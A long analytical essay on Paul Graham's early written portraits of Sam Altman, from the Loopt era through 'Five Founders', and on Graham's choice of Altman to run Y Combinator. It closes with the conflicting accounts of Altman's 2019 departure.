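# Paul Graham's early portraits of Sam Altman and his choice of Altman to lead Y Combinator

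## Graham, Altman and the first descriptions, 2005 to 2007

Paul Graham is a programmer, essayist and investor who founded Y Combinator (YC) with three others. The firm gives very young technology companies a small investment and a lot of advice in return for a share in each. In 2005, YC picked Sam Altman, a 19-year-old in his second year at Stanford University, for the first group of founders it funded. Graham wrote about him admiringly several times over the next four years, and made him president of YC in 2014.

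Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and that "ushered in the AI boom", as Heath (2026) writes in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, reported on his appearance in that role at an Amazon Web Services conference in December 2026. People still quote what Graham wrote about Altman as a college student two decades ago largely because of the job he holds now.

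Graham made his money from Viaweb, a web software company he started with Robert Morris in 1995. Yahoo bought it three years later and turned it into Yahoo Store. In 2001 Graham began publishing essays on his website, which by his count has drawn around 25 million page views a year. Many of the essays are about startups, and programmers were reading them well before YC existed.

### The Summer Founders Program

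YC began on a walk home from dinner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 11 March 2005. Graham had been telling Jessica Livingston, who worked at an investment bank and whom he later married, what was wrong with venture capital firms, which invest large sums in young companies. He thought these firms should make more and smaller investments, and back programmers, including younger ones, instead of "suits". Graham (2012) recalls in *How Y Combinator Started* that he and Livingston had decided to start their own firm by the time they turned onto his street. He put in $100,000. Morris and Trevor Blackwell, another former colleague, put in $50,000 each.

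None of the partners knew how to be an investor, so they decided to practise on students. In *Summer Founders Program*, Graham (2005) invited people to spend the summer starting a company, arguing that many who could do it never try because the prospect intimidates them when they are young. That April, Graham (2005) described the scheme as an experiment to find the lower age limit for founders. He counted 227 applications at the time, but his later memoir gives 225 (Graham, 2021). The partners interviewed about 20 groups and funded eight, at $6,000 per founder. The usual pair of founders therefore received $12,000, in return for 6% of the company. These terms may have been less fixed than they sound, since Altman remembers YC setting a different valuation for each company.

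The eight groups included the founders of Reddit, and Justin Kan and Emmett Shear, who later founded Twitch. Altman came with Loopt, software that let people share their location through their mobile phones. The payments company Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012, according to Y Combinator (2015). Altman described his interview on The Social Radars, a podcast that Livingston hosts with Carolynn Levy, who was once Altman's lawyer. He already knew Graham's essays, and heard about the program from Blake Ross, one of the people behind the Firefox browser, who lived in the same dormitory. He had accepted a summer internship at Goldman Sachs. He flew overnight to Cambridge without his co-founders, showed a demo, and spent 40 minutes with the four partners, mostly brainstorming. Graham phoned during dinner to offer the money, and Altman accepted immediately.

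In a well-known anecdote, Altman tells YC, "I'm a sophomore and I'm coming." Livingston, who has seen the email, said on the podcast that Altman had written much more politely that he was a sophomore, in case some applications had got mixed up.

Altman doesn't sound especially bold in his own account either. He expected to try Loopt for a summer, see it fail, and go back to school having had fun. He told the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in an interview that Y Combinator (2018) published, that he "fell into" entrepreneurship accidentally. But by the end of the summer he hoped that he and his two partners would never become juniors, according to *Stars Rise at Startup Summer Camp* (2005), a Wired report from that September. Loopt was close to a deal to test its software with one of the largest American phone companies and was talking to prominent venture capital firms, one of which, Sequoia,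 did invest.

In October, Graham published his own report on the summer, *What I Did this Summer* (Graham, 2005), in which he predicted that three or four of the eight companies would make it. He did not name Altman, but he told a story about a founder who had arranged to meet executives at a big phone carrier and found that the hardest part was getting a rental company to give him a car, because he was too young. Livingston tells the same story about Altman, so this is very probably Altman's first appearance in Graham's essays. Graham used the story to show how responsible the whole group had been.

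Graham invested in the people he wrote about. YC ran on its founders' own money in those years, so they kept all the returns, and Graham gained if Loopt's value rose. The essays also brought YC its applicants. Graham says in the memoir that he had never imagined essays as a way to get "deal flow", investors' term for a supply of companies to choose from, but that they turned out to be the perfect source. In The Social Radars' *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026) he recalls adding a link that invited readers to apply. Public praise for Loopt therefore helped a company he partly owned and advertised YC as the firm that had spotted it.

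Graham was never a disinterested judge of Altman, and his praise should be read with that in mind. His interest doesn't make the praise insincere, though. He told his readers that YC had funded Loopt, and some of his advice in the same essays would have led fewer people to apply to YC.

### Bill Gates at 19

*A Student's Guide to Startups*, dated October 2006, began as a talk at MIT. By then Graham had changed his mind about students. A year earlier he had found no correlation between the first founders' ages, which ranged from 18 to 28, and how well they were doing. He now wrote that YC's "party line" was to tell people to wait until they graduate (Graham, 2006).

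Graham argues that being a student gives founders an excuse for failing. If a student's summer company goes nowhere, the student returns to class in the autumn and nobody sees a failure, because the student's occupation is still "student". Someone who starts a company a year later, after graduating, has no such excuse. Graham thinks the opinion of their peers motivates founders more than the hope of getting rich. He also thinks that even successful startups come close to failing. If both are true, a slightly weaker fear of looking bad can be enough to make a company fail.

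Graham himself brings up Altman as a counterexample. Altman had just finished his sophomore year when YC funded him, and Graham calls his startup, Loopt, "probably the most promising of all the startups we've funded so far". Graham explains that Altman "is a very unusual guy" and remembers thinking, within about three minutes of meeting him, that "this is what Bill Gates must have been like when he was 19".

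The words "must have been" matter here. Graham had no 19-year-old Gates in his memory to compare Altman with. On the 2026 podcast he explained that he had always wondered what Gates could have been like at the age when he started Microsoft, and that meeting Altman seemed to give him the answer. Gates at 19 was also already part of his case for young founders: he had cited him, along with Michael Dell, in the October 2005 report. So the line records how strongly Altman struck Graham, and which slot in Graham's thinking he filled. It says little about any particular trait the two men shared. (In the 2026 retelling the three minutes have become "the first minute".)

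Graham then defends giving advice that Altman, his best example, had ignored. He tells a probably apocryphal story about a violinist who told all the musicians who played for him that they lacked the talent to turn professional. The answer served them all, because only those who doubted themselves believed him and gave up. YC would likewise fund only those undergraduates it couldn't talk out of starting a company. Such advice allows for exceptions, and a student who read about Altman and thought "that's me" was responding more or less as Graham intended.

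Altman comes up again later in the essay, when Graham discusses why young founders fail. Graham says they build things that look like class projects. A class project has a fixed, usually artificial problem and a professor who gives credit for effort, whereas startup founders have to keep revising their idea of the problem, and their users don't care how hard they worked. Most people learn this from having a job, which also rids them of what Graham calls the "flake reflex", the child's habit of saying "I can't" when something gets hard. A perceptive student can learn it without a job. "Sam Altman did," he writes. "He must have, because Loopt is no class project."

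Here Graham is inferring the founder's qualities from a company that was still young. But Altman later told Livingston and Levy that Loopt was barely a project when he applied, and that without YC it would have stayed in the dorm room. If so, some of what Graham admired in October 2006 came from Altman's summer at YC. Altman thinks he learned most of his business skills in those three months, because he had to.

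Altman recalled that he expected to fail and go back to Stanford, which is much like the way out Graham was warning students about. This could support Graham, since Altman had a way out and didn't take it. It could equally mean that having one matters less than Graham thought.

### The 40-year-old inside

Five months later, Graham (2007) returned to the question of age in *Why to Not Not Start a Startup*, which goes through sixteen reasons people give for not starting a company and tries to sort the good ones from the bad. The first is being too young. He writes that YC had set out to find the lower age limit and had mostly discovered how fuzzy it is. The limit might be as low as 16, though YC did not look below 18 because minors can't legally enter into contracts. Altman, whom he calls "the most successful founder we've funded so far", was only 19 when YC backed him.

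Graham immediately warns against generalising from Altman, whom he calls "an outlying data point". At 19, Altman "seemed like he had a 40 year old inside him", whereas some other 19-year-olds "are 12 inside". Graham argues that people become adults at very different ages, and that anyone who has become one is old enough to start a company.

Graham offers two tests of maturity, which he says he realised existed after meeting Altman. He had felt that he was talking to someone much older, and wondered afterwards what he was measuring.

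The first is the flake reflex again. A child asked to do something hard can cry or plead "I'm just a kid", and the adults will usually relent. Adults can't get out of hard things this way. Some flake anyway, but other people soon stop relying on them.

The second test is how someone reacts to a challenge. If an adult says "that's a stupid idea", a child may slink away or rebel. Graham considers both responses childish, because rebelling accepts the other person's superiority as much as giving in does. The adult response is to look the speaker in the eye and ask, "Really? Why do you think so?", and so consider whether the remark is right, regardless of the speaker's rank.

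This is rather good observation, and an interviewer could use the second test, but it is weaker as evidence about Altman. Graham had the impression first and then worked out the criteria by asking himself what had caused it, so Altman could hardly have failed them. The first test also doesn't set Altman apart from the rest of his batch. Graham had written in the October 2005 report that he couldn't think of a time when any of the groups failed to do something they had promised, even by being late for an appointment.

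On the second test, Altman's own memory of that summer points the other way. He recalls being "eager to please" and ready to do whatever the adults said when Graham told him he would have to get good at business. He gave this description twenty years later, and a person can be eager to please and still answer a challenge calmly, but it doesn't quite match the unawed equal in Graham's essay.

It is unclear how far to trust Graham's first impressions. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that Livingston was better than he was at practically everything to do with people, partly because he had less natural ability and partly because he cared less. He was thinking of social protocol as much as of picking founders, but a judgment of Altman made in three minutes still needed other evidence, and in 2007 that evidence was Loopt.

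"Most successful" was partly a forecast. By Graham's count, at least four of the first eight startups had succeeded, and three of those had already been acquired. The fourth, Loopt, had not, but Graham wrote that it was doing so well it "could probably be acquired in about ten minutes" if its founders wished. He therefore ranked Altman above founders who had already sold their companies, based on a sale he expected Altman could make. Graham may well have known things about Loopt's business that justified this, but he gave his readers no figures. His more famous remark, about Altman on an island of cannibals, came in 2008, when Loopt's outcome was still unknown.

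### Later advice to teenagers

Graham still tells most young people to wait. In September 2025 he wrote on X that high-school students who hope to found a company one day probably shouldn't start one yet. He argued that people learn fastest by working on whatever they are most curious about, whereas founders have to work on whatever users want. Coacci (2025) reported this advice in the Fortune article *YC co-founder who backed Airbnb, Dropbox, and Reddit says high school isn’t* and presented Altman as the rare exception. However, the article's lines about Altman come from the 2007 essay, and the posts it quotes don't mention him.

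Graham brought up Altman in March 2026, on The Social Radars. He said he disliked the trend of founders skipping college, and was thinking of writing an essay called "Go to College". He now used Altman, who had left college after two years, as a contrast, saying there was a big difference between that and never going at all. He still allowed for exceptions. One 16-year-old founder, whom Graham called "a very unusual guy", had refused to be talked out of his startup, and Graham thought he was probably right.

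## The island of cannibals and the five founders, 2008 to 2009

Graham's best-known line about Altman comes from *A Fundraising Survival Guide* (2008), an essay of advice on raising money. Graham calls fundraising the second hardest part of starting a startup, after making something people want. Founders have few investors to approach, and those investors make large decisions about things they don't understand and tend to copy one another. Founders who expect fundraising to be easy get demoralised and give up. The fifth of Graham's techniques for surviving the process is "Be independent".

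### Independence and the cannibals

Graham starts with financial independence. YC calls a startup "ramen profitable", after the cheap instant noodles, when it makes just enough to pay its founders' living expenses. For two founders in their early twenties, that might be as little as $2,000 a month. Such a company isn't yet a success. When Graham defined the term more carefully in July 2009, he explained that the main benefit is time. The founders can still raise money, but they don't have to do it right away, so investors can't wear them down by stalling.

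Investors also like these companies more because they can see that the founders have thought about making money, know how to keep costs low and, above all, don't need investors.

Graham explains why this matters so much to investors by describing how YC's own partners talked. When they expected a startup to do well, they found themselves saying that the founders could take care of themselves, rather than that they were really smart or had a great idea. The qualities that came up were "toughness, adaptability, determination". A footnote adds that intelligence matters too, but everyone YC funds has already passed a certain threshold. Graham thinks investors know this, at least unconsciously, and that they like founders who don't need them because the same quality makes founders succeed.

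Graham gives Altman as his example of this quality. "You could parachute him into an island full of cannibals", he writes, and if you came back in five years "he'd be the king". A founder like Altman doesn't need profits to convince investors that he will succeed with or without them. Graham adds that Altman wasn't profitable and convinced them anyway. Graham says that not everyone has Altman's "deal-making ability", and that he lacks it himself. Founders without it can become profitable and use their numbers to convince investors.

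To make his point, Graham only had to say that Altman would survive among the cannibals. His joke also makes Altman their king, which turns an example about managing without help into one about ruling other people.

The argument also has a gap, because Altman's company was not independent in the sense Graham started with. Loopt had money from two large venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and New Enterprise Associates, according to Y Combinator's page on the company. It also needed contracts with American mobile operators. When Altman discussed Loopt's early days on a YC radio show in 2015, Y Combinator highlighted his account of securing those contracts, a key milestone for the company. So Graham illustrated independence with a founder who depended heavily on other people's agreement and was very good at getting it. That skill may well draw on toughness and determination, but an investor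 won over by a persuasive founder has different evidence from one who has looked at a profitable company's accounts.

The same essay gives reasons to distrust the investor's impression. Graham writes that all investors, YC included, are "by ordinary standards incompetent", and that the biggest factor in their opinion of a startup is what other investors think of it. If he is right, Altman's success in raising money is weak evidence of how good Loopt was.

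The evidence for toughness is fairly thin too. Graham reports which qualities YC's partners mentioned when they predicted success, but they had started investing only three years earlier. He says founders need these qualities "to the extent we're correct". He was just as cautious in *The (Actual) FR Interview* when asked how quickly YC could tell whether a startup would succeed, replying, "We can never tell for sure."

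### Five Founders

In 2009 the business magazine Inc. asked Graham to name the five most interesting startup founders of the previous 30 years. Graham (2009), in *Five Founders*, decided that the best test was their influence on him. He considered whom he used as examples when he advised startups and whom he found himself quoting. Because he wasn't ranking founders by achievement, it is less strange that Altman, still in his early twenties, appears beside Steve Jobs.

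Graham chose Jobs for his sense of design, and for having stayed interesting for 30 years. He chose TJ Rodgers, who founded the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, for his essays, from which Graham had reconstructed Rodgers's "brutally candid" way of thinking. Larry Page and Sergey Brin share an entry, for which Graham apologizes. He chose them for betting that if Google hired the best programmers, it could work out the rest of the business along the way. The fourth entry is Paul Buchheit, who wrote the original Gmail and the first prototype of Google's advertising product AdSense, and came up with the motto "Don't be evil". Graham told every startup he funded about Buchheit's point that it is better at first to have a few users who really love you than many who kind of like you.

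Altman comes fifth on the list. Graham says he had been told not to mention founders of companies YC had funded, but that Altman "can't be stopped by such flimsy rules". He adds, "If he wants to be on this list, he's going to be." But Graham himself chose to ignore the rule when he wrote the list, and nothing in the essay suggests that Altman asked to be included. The rule wasn't obviously flimsy, since Graham owned part of Altman's company, Loopt, through YC.

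Graham then says, more seriously, that Altman and Jobs are the two founders he refers to most when advising startups. On design he asks "What would Steve do?", and on "questions of strategy or ambition" he asks "What would Sama do?", using Altman's online name.

In each of the other entries, Graham mentions something the founder had made or written, or an idea he had tried out. In Altman's entry, he mentions no product, decision or saying, and doesn't name Loopt. Graham presumably gave founders examples in person, but readers of the essay who wanted to ask what Sama would do had no examples to work from.

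### The doctrine of the elect

Graham instead offers a general lesson he learned from meeting Altman, that "the doctrine of the elect applies to startups". In Calvinist theology, the elect are the people God has already chosen for salvation, and nobody can earn a place among them. Graham borrows the idea that who a person is can determine an outcome in advance. He immediately adds that the doctrine applies "way less than most people think", and that investing in startups isn't like trying to pick the winner of a horse race. But he believes a few people have "such force of will that they're going to get whatever they want".

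His view of ordinary founders was quite different. A month earlier Graham (2009), in *Relentlessly Resourceful*, had used those two words to sum up what makes a good one. The opposite is "hapless", which to him means letting the world have its way with you. Being relentless isn't enough, because founders meet new kinds of difficulty and can't tell in advance whether they are about to run into foam or granite. They have to keep trying new things, much as a running back in American football changes direction to get downfield. After four years of trying to teach this, Graham thought that "surprisingly often" he could. Some people were constitutionally passive, but many had a latent ability that someone only needed to bring out. (He also admitted to being "pathologically optimistic" about people's ability to change.)

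The two essays are compatible if most good founders can learn what they need and a very few also start with an extra quality, force of will. That quality is much harder to check for than resourcefulness. An observer can judge whether founders are resourceful by watching what they do when something blocks them, but Graham describes force of will only by its result, which is that the person gets what he wants.

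He came closer to taking it apart that September, in an essay on determination. Graham (2009) argues there that determination consists of willfulness, balanced by discipline and aimed by ambition. Willfulness means having to have what you want, no matter what, and he thinks that very strong wills are mostly inborn. People can cultivate discipline and ambition. His image is a slippery melon seed pinched between two fingers, one standing for will and the other for discipline. A harder pinch sends it further, but if one finger presses more than the other it shoots off to the side. A footnote turns this into a rough formula. With $w$ for will and $d$ for discipline, the strength of someone's determination varies with

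$$wd^m - k|w - d|^n$$

The first term grows with both will and discipline, and the second subtracts a penalty when they are unequal. Graham gives no values for the constants, but if $m$ and $k$ are 1 and $n$ is 2, someone with a discipline of 2 scores 5 with a will of 3 and −4 with a will of 6. A stronger will can therefore lower the score. Graham explains that the more willful you are, the less anyone except yourself can argue with you, and "someone has to argue with you".

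Graham thanks Altman for reading a draft of this essay but doesn't use him as an example. If the essay is right, a strong will isn't enough without discipline to match. Graham may have thought Altman had plenty of discipline, but *Five Founders* mentions only his will.

Graham's terms of praise are easy to confuse. A company is financially independent if it can survive without its next investment. A determined person keeps going when others would give up, but could still lack deal-making ability, which is skill at getting other people to agree to things. Graham said he lacked that skill himself. Saying that someone has force of will is the strongest of these claims, because it includes a prediction that the person will succeed.

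### Honesty and rules

A dishonest person could have all of these qualities. Graham (2013) comes close to making this point in *How to Convince Investors*. He calls people "formidable" if they seem likely to get what they want whatever is in the way, which is close to how he had described Altman. He says that a handful of people are really good at seeming formidable, some because they are and others because they are "more or less con artists". Altman appears in the essay only among the people thanked for reading drafts, and nothing suggests that Graham had him in mind. But the essay shows that Graham didn't treat seeming sure to succeed as proof of good character.

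He was also fairly relaxed about bluffing investors. In a footnote to the 2008 guide, he wrote that when venture capitalists ask who else a founder is talking to, the "optimal" answer is to say it would be improper to name names, while implying that several other firms are about to make offers. He advised founders to try this only if they understood how to do it. By 2013 he was calling a similar bluff the most common lie told to investors, though still "arguably" permissible. He advised most founders to stick to the truth because they wouldn't be able to carry off the bluff.

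Graham came closest to discussing Altman's own morals in *What We Look for in Founders* (Graham, 2010), a piece for Forbes that includes "naughtiness" among the qualities YC wants. He says that the most successful founders are usually good people who care about getting the big moral questions right, but that they "delight in breaking rules, but not rules that matter". He gives Altman as an example. YC had asked Altman what application question would help it find more people like him, and he suggested asking about a time when applicants had hacked something to their advantage, meaning that they had beaten the system. It became one of the questions YC paid most attention to. Graham doesn't explain how to tell which rules matter, or what happens when a founder and everyone else disagree about it.

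None of this is evidence that Altman was dishonest. Graham was writing about fundraising and influence, and had no particular reason to vouch for anyone's character. He later wrote that YC refused to fund people whose characters its partners doubted, so he presumably thought well of Altman's. But he didn't credit Altman with benevolence until 2014, and he didn't consider in either the 2008 or the 2009 portrait what Altman would do with power once he had it.

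### What became of Loopt and FriendFeed

Loopt grew for a while after these essays. By the spring of 2010 it worked across all the American carriers and had more than 3 million users, according to Altman's interview in The Next Web's *Loopt CEO Sam Altman sees new advertising possibilities for location* (2010). Two years later he sold it to Green Dot, which agreed to pay $43.4 million in cash, including about $9.8 million set aside to keep key employees, and announced in April that it had completed the purchase (Green Dot, 2012). Without the retention money the price was about $33.6 million. Loopt had raised more than $30 million in venture capital, so as a group its investors can't have made much.

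Green Dot wanted the team and technology for its own banking and payment products. Ohanian (2012) reported in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M* that Loopt's 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile development group in Silicon Valley and that Loopt's products would shut down. The critic Dave Karpf, in *Paul Graham and the Cult of the Founder*, calls the company a failure. That seems a little harsh for something that began as a student project and reached millions of phones, but the service did not last. Readers would not have expected this outcome for the startup Graham had called his most promising in 2006.

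The sale doesn't settle whether Altman could have succeeded "with or without" investors, because Loopt always had them. With their help, it did modestly.

*Five Founders* contains another prediction, about Buchheit, who had recently co-founded FriendFeed, a service for sharing things online. Graham wrote that someone responsible for three of Google's biggest ideas "is going to come up with more". Four months later Facebook (2009) announced that it was buying FriendFeed, which had 12 employees. The price was $15 million in cash plus $32.5 million in Facebook stock, according to NDTV's *Facebook Pulling the Plug on FriendFeed in April*. FriendFeed therefore sold for slightly more than Loopt, after less than two years. Facebook closed it in April 2015, when few people still used it.

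FriendFeed didn't last as a company either, but Graham's prediction was about ideas, and that held up better. The Next Web's *Facebook buys FriendFeed* (2009) credits FriendFeed with pioneering the "likes" and comments that Facebook then introduced. SiliconANGLE (2015) reports that the core of its code went into the Facebook feed, which over a billion people were using. Buchheit had three co-founders, and some of these ideas predate Graham's essay, so the prediction wasn't a clear success. Still, Graham based it on things Buchheit had already done, and he said what kind of thing would come next.

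The prediction about Altman has neither of these advantages. If he wanted Loopt to become a large, lasting company, he didn't get it, and the sale counts against Graham. A defender could reply that by 2012 Altman wanted to sell, and did, or that he wanted success in general and Loopt was only his first attempt. Either may be true, but inferring what Altman wanted from what he got makes the claim impossible to refute.

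A fair test would need an aim that Altman had stated beforehand, and a date. It would also need the names of any other founders whom Graham privately rated as highly, to see how many of them failed. Graham deserves some credit for naming Altman in public while it was still unclear whether Loopt would succeed, since he could have waited and claimed afterwards to have known.

In his cannibal remark, Graham said Altman would be king in five years, a period that ended in August 2013. In March 2013, Green Dot appointed Altman, then 27 and an executive vice president there, to its eight-member board (Green Dot, 2013). This was a good position for someone his age, but well short of what Graham had predicted. Altman came closer in February 2014, when he became president of YC, but Graham gave him that job.

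## Choosing Altman to run Y Combinator, and the dispute over how it ended

Graham began to think about leaving YC in 2010, when Robert Morris told him to make sure that it "isn't the last cool thing you do". Graham could remember Morris giving him unsolicited advice only once before. In his 2021 memoir, Graham writes that he gradually understood the remark as advice to quit. YC was doing well, but it had crowded out his work on Arc, a programming language, and was starting to crowd out his essays. He reasoned that he would have to leave eventually unless YC was his life's work, and he decided that it wasn't.

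In the summer of 2012 Graham's mother had a stroke, caused by a blood clot from colon cancer. On one of his flights to Oregon to see her, he realised he was ready to hand YC over. He and Livingston also had a second child that year, and he told The Social Radars that he retired partly because he worried about having enough time for both children.

He asked Livingston if she wanted to be president. She didn't, so they decided to try to recruit Altman.

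### Recruiting Altman

Altman kept coming to YC's dinners while he was running Loopt, and YC sent founders to him for advice on raising money. According to Ankeny's *Meet Y Combinator's Bold Whiz Kid Boss*, he had been a part-time partner since 2011. Graham says that part-time partners had no duties and no pay. Ankeny describes a search that passed over "the usual suspects", but Graham said on the podcast that he hadn't considered lots of options, because Altman was "obviously it".

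Altman turned Graham down at first. Graham writes that Altman wanted to start a company to make nuclear reactors. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, Altman instead stressed that he was unhappy with how Loopt had gone, wanted to build a good company, and was "proud not to be an investor". He had started a small venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, after selling Loopt, so he presumably meant that he didn't want investing to be his main job. The two explanations seem compatible, since in both he wanted to run a company. Altman says Graham eventually persuaded him by arguing that running YC is closer to running a company than to being an investor.

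Altman agreed in October 2013, more than a year after Graham started asking. Graham's accounts differ on when Altman took over. In his memoir, Graham gives the winter 2014 batch, but in his announcement of 21 February 2014, when that batch was already under way, he gives the "next batch". The difference probably reflects a gradual handover. In late 2013, while his mother was dying, Graham left more and more of the work to Altman, but he stayed until March to help the winter startups through Demo Day, when they present to investors.

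Graham explained in 2026 why he had been so sure. He had thought that Altman "gets whatever he wants in life", so if Altman could succeed only by making YC succeed, YC couldn't fail. This reasoning turns the idea of force of will from *Five Founders* into an argument for hiring Altman. It holds only if Altman wanted YC to do well more than he wanted anything else, and Graham did nothing to make sure of that. He now thinks he should have told Altman that he couldn't work on anything else.

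One of the podcast's hosts suggested that Altman might have refused on those terms. Graham disagreed. He thought Altman didn't yet know what else he wanted to do and came up with his other schemes after taking over. That is hard to reconcile with the memoir, in which Altman had already turned YC down to pursue one scheme, the reactors. The host may well be right, since Graham had spent a year learning that Altman had ambitions outside YC.

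### Giving up control

The four founders had always controlled YC through a company they owned together. Graham wanted YC to last for a long time, and thought it couldn't if the founders stayed in control. He, Livingston, Morris and Blackwell therefore agreed on "a complete changing of the guard". If Altman said yes, they would let him reorganise YC. Graham and Morris would retire, and Livingston and Blackwell would become ordinary partners. Altman (2019) recalled that one of the things he and Graham had talked about most was how to make YC last.

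People who appoint a successor usually keep a way to dismiss him, but Graham says Y Combinator's founders no longer had one by 2019.

In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) explained publicly that YC needed to grow and that "I'm not the best person to grow it". He believed that starting a startup was becoming a normal thing to do, so there would be far more startups in ten years and YC would have to grow in proportion to fund them. He didn't mention Morris's advice or his family, which were his private reasons for wanting to leave. Those reasons are compatible with his public explanation of why he wanted Altman.

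### "Fundamentally benevolent"

In the same announcement Graham called Altman one of the rare people who are "both fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent". In his essays of 2008 and 2009, Graham had described Altman as someone who would get what he wanted, but hadn't said whether that would be good for other people. Now he vouched for Altman's intentions as well, and by writing "and yet" he conceded that being so effective doesn't guarantee good intentions.

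Graham added that benevolence is "an essential quality in early stage investing", though few people realise it. He didn't explain why, but his description of the job on The Social Radars suggests a reason. YC's partners spent most of their time on companies that were never going to amount to much, because those had the most problems. An investor who cared only about returns would have neglected them. YC's partners tried to rescue the ones with promising founders. With the ones that seemed doomed, they went into what they called "palliative care mode", which meant being very nice to the founders while the company failed. They also confronted investors who treated YC's startups badly. Young founders who have never dealt with investors need someone to stand up for them, and can't easily tell whether an adviser is on their side.

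Kindness was also good for business. Graham thinks YC grew mainly because founders told their friends it had helped them. This makes it hard to tell whether an investor is benevolent, because one who cared only about his reputation would usually behave in much the same way. Graham said on the podcast that he has so much energy for advising startups because their ideas interest him, like a constant supply of puzzles, and "not because I'm benevolent".

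As evidence of Altman's judgment, Graham wrote that he went to Altman when he wanted a second opinion on a hard problem. He gave no evidence of Altman's benevolence, not even an example of something kind Altman had done. But he had known Altman for almost nine years by then, so he was no longer relying on a three-minute impression. He also wrote that Livingston, whose judgment of people he trusts more than his own, agreed that Altman was the best person to make YC grow. Her agreement was about the job, though, and the founders Graham was writing to wanted to know that YC would still feel the same.

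The claim may also be narrower than it sounds. Graham was writing about early-stage investing, where founders need the goodwill of the investors who fund them. He was well placed to see how Altman treated founders, but that doesn't show whether Altman would be as considerate towards colleagues, or towards people whose interests conflicted with his own. The complaints about Altman's presidency came from colleagues.

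### Altman's five years

YC grew from eight startups in 2005 to over 200 in the winter 2019 batch, which was 25% bigger than the previous one, according to Y Combinator (2019). More than 12,000 had applied, and YC's partners made the batch bigger rather than turn away a lot of great founders. About 30% of the companies in it had come through Startup School, a free online course. Altman had announced the course in *YC Changes* and said he would teach it himself.

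Altman also changed what YC funded. He told Stratechery that the first big thing he tried to do was back "hard tech", companies working on difficult science and engineering, and that YC started funding supersonic aircraft, fusion, fission and synthetic biology. He set up YC Research, which was supporting four groups at the time of *YC Changes*. They worked on basic income, cities, computing research and, at OpenAI, artificial intelligence.

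Altman describes the YC presidency as a job with limited power, unlike that of the king in Graham's joke about the cannibals. YC owned only a small share of each company, so he could tell founders that they were making a big mistake or hurting the community, but he couldn't give them orders. "At best you can govern", he told Fortune in a 2026 interview (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). He says he still uses this lesson at OpenAI.

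Graham kept some influence over Altman. Around 2015, people on Twitter demanded that YC drop the investor Peter Thiel, a part-time partner, because of his politics. Altman had already been planning to drop Thiel because he did almost nothing as a partner. Graham told Altman not to set the precedent of firing someone for supporting the wrong party, and Thiel stayed.

Graham had asked for growth and got it, and on a podcast in 2026 he still called Altman the obvious choice. But one of the hosts said that Altman's other interests had made YC feel like the shoemaker's child who goes barefoot. Someone, apparently Graham, also said that for long periods nobody paid much attention to running YC, and that it survived because it was so fundamentally strong. He may have been including the years after Altman left, but if he is right, YC's growth in numbers is weaker evidence of how well Altman ran it.

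### March to May 2019

OpenAI took up more and more of Altman's time. He says it was at first one of six YC research projects, and one of hundreds of companies he was spending time on, but then he became "obsessed" with it. It was a nonprofit laboratory with no plan for a product. On the podcast, Graham and the hosts took this as a sign that Altman hadn't expected it to become so large, since he could easily have raised money for a company instead.

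YC announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was giving up the presidency. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that he would remain as chairman. YC's blog post, quoted by Modgil in *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*, said he was "transitioning to Chairman of YC" and had passed his operational responsibilities to other partners. He would have more time for OpenAI while still sharing responsibility for YC's long-term success.

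The following Monday, OpenAI (2019) announced that it was creating a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need. Altman was its chief executive.

On 20 May Altman wrote that Geoff Ralston, a partner at YC for eight years, was taking over as president. Altman said he would "remain an advisor" but didn't mention being chairman. The paragraph about him no longer appears in the March post on YC's site. Neither YC nor Altman explained in these posts why he had gone from chairman to adviser in ten weeks.

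### Asked to leave, or asked to choose

For more than four years the public story was that Altman had stepped down. Then in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive, the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Graham had flown from the UK to San Francisco "to give his protégé the boot". LittleSis' *Sam Altman and Paul Graham had a social relationship* quotes the sentence. Elsewhere the Post wrote more mildly that Graham had asked Altman to leave. Others soon called it a firing. Al-Sibai wrote in *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* that Graham "did the sacking".

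Graham answered in the Wall Street Journal that December. He said that if anyone had "fired" Altman, it was Livingston, but that the word was wrong because Altman "agreed immediately". The Journal also reported that Altman had proposed becoming chairman to smooth his exit, and had announced this on YC's website before the partners agreed to it. According to the Journal, they never agreed, which would explain why the title vanished.

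Benzinga's *Paul Graham Clears Air On Sam Altman's Departure From Y Combinator* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in May 2024 that YC had fired Altman and that this had been "hushed up at the time". Graham replied with his fullest statement, writing that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. By his account, when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work there full-time, YC should find someone else, and he agreed. Graham said they would have been equally happy if Altman had found someone else to run OpenAI: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

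The dates are hard to reconcile with this account. YC announced Altman's move three days before OpenAI published anything, but Graham places the conversation after OpenAI's announcement. So does the version on The Social Radars, in which a "heart to heart" with Altman follows a press release.

There are at least two possible explanations. Graham and Livingston may have known about the plan in advance. OpenAI's policy director told TechCrunch that it had been talking to everyone involved for more than a year, and YC had supported OpenAI from early on. In that case Graham has merged a private warning with the public announcement. Alternatively, the conversation may have taken place after 11 March and been about replacing Altman altogether. That fits the podcast version, in which Altman is asked whether he agrees that YC needs a successor, and Ralston's appointment in May. But it would mean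 that Altman had already given up day-to-day work at YC before anyone told him to choose, so the conversation can't explain why he gave it up.

### The New Yorker's account

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. John Gruber quotes its passage on YC in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*. According to Farrow and Marantz, several partners had become so frustrated with Altman by 2018 that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then spoke frankly with Altman. Afterwards Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Farrow and Marantz write that in private Graham has been "unambiguous" that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and that he once told YC colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

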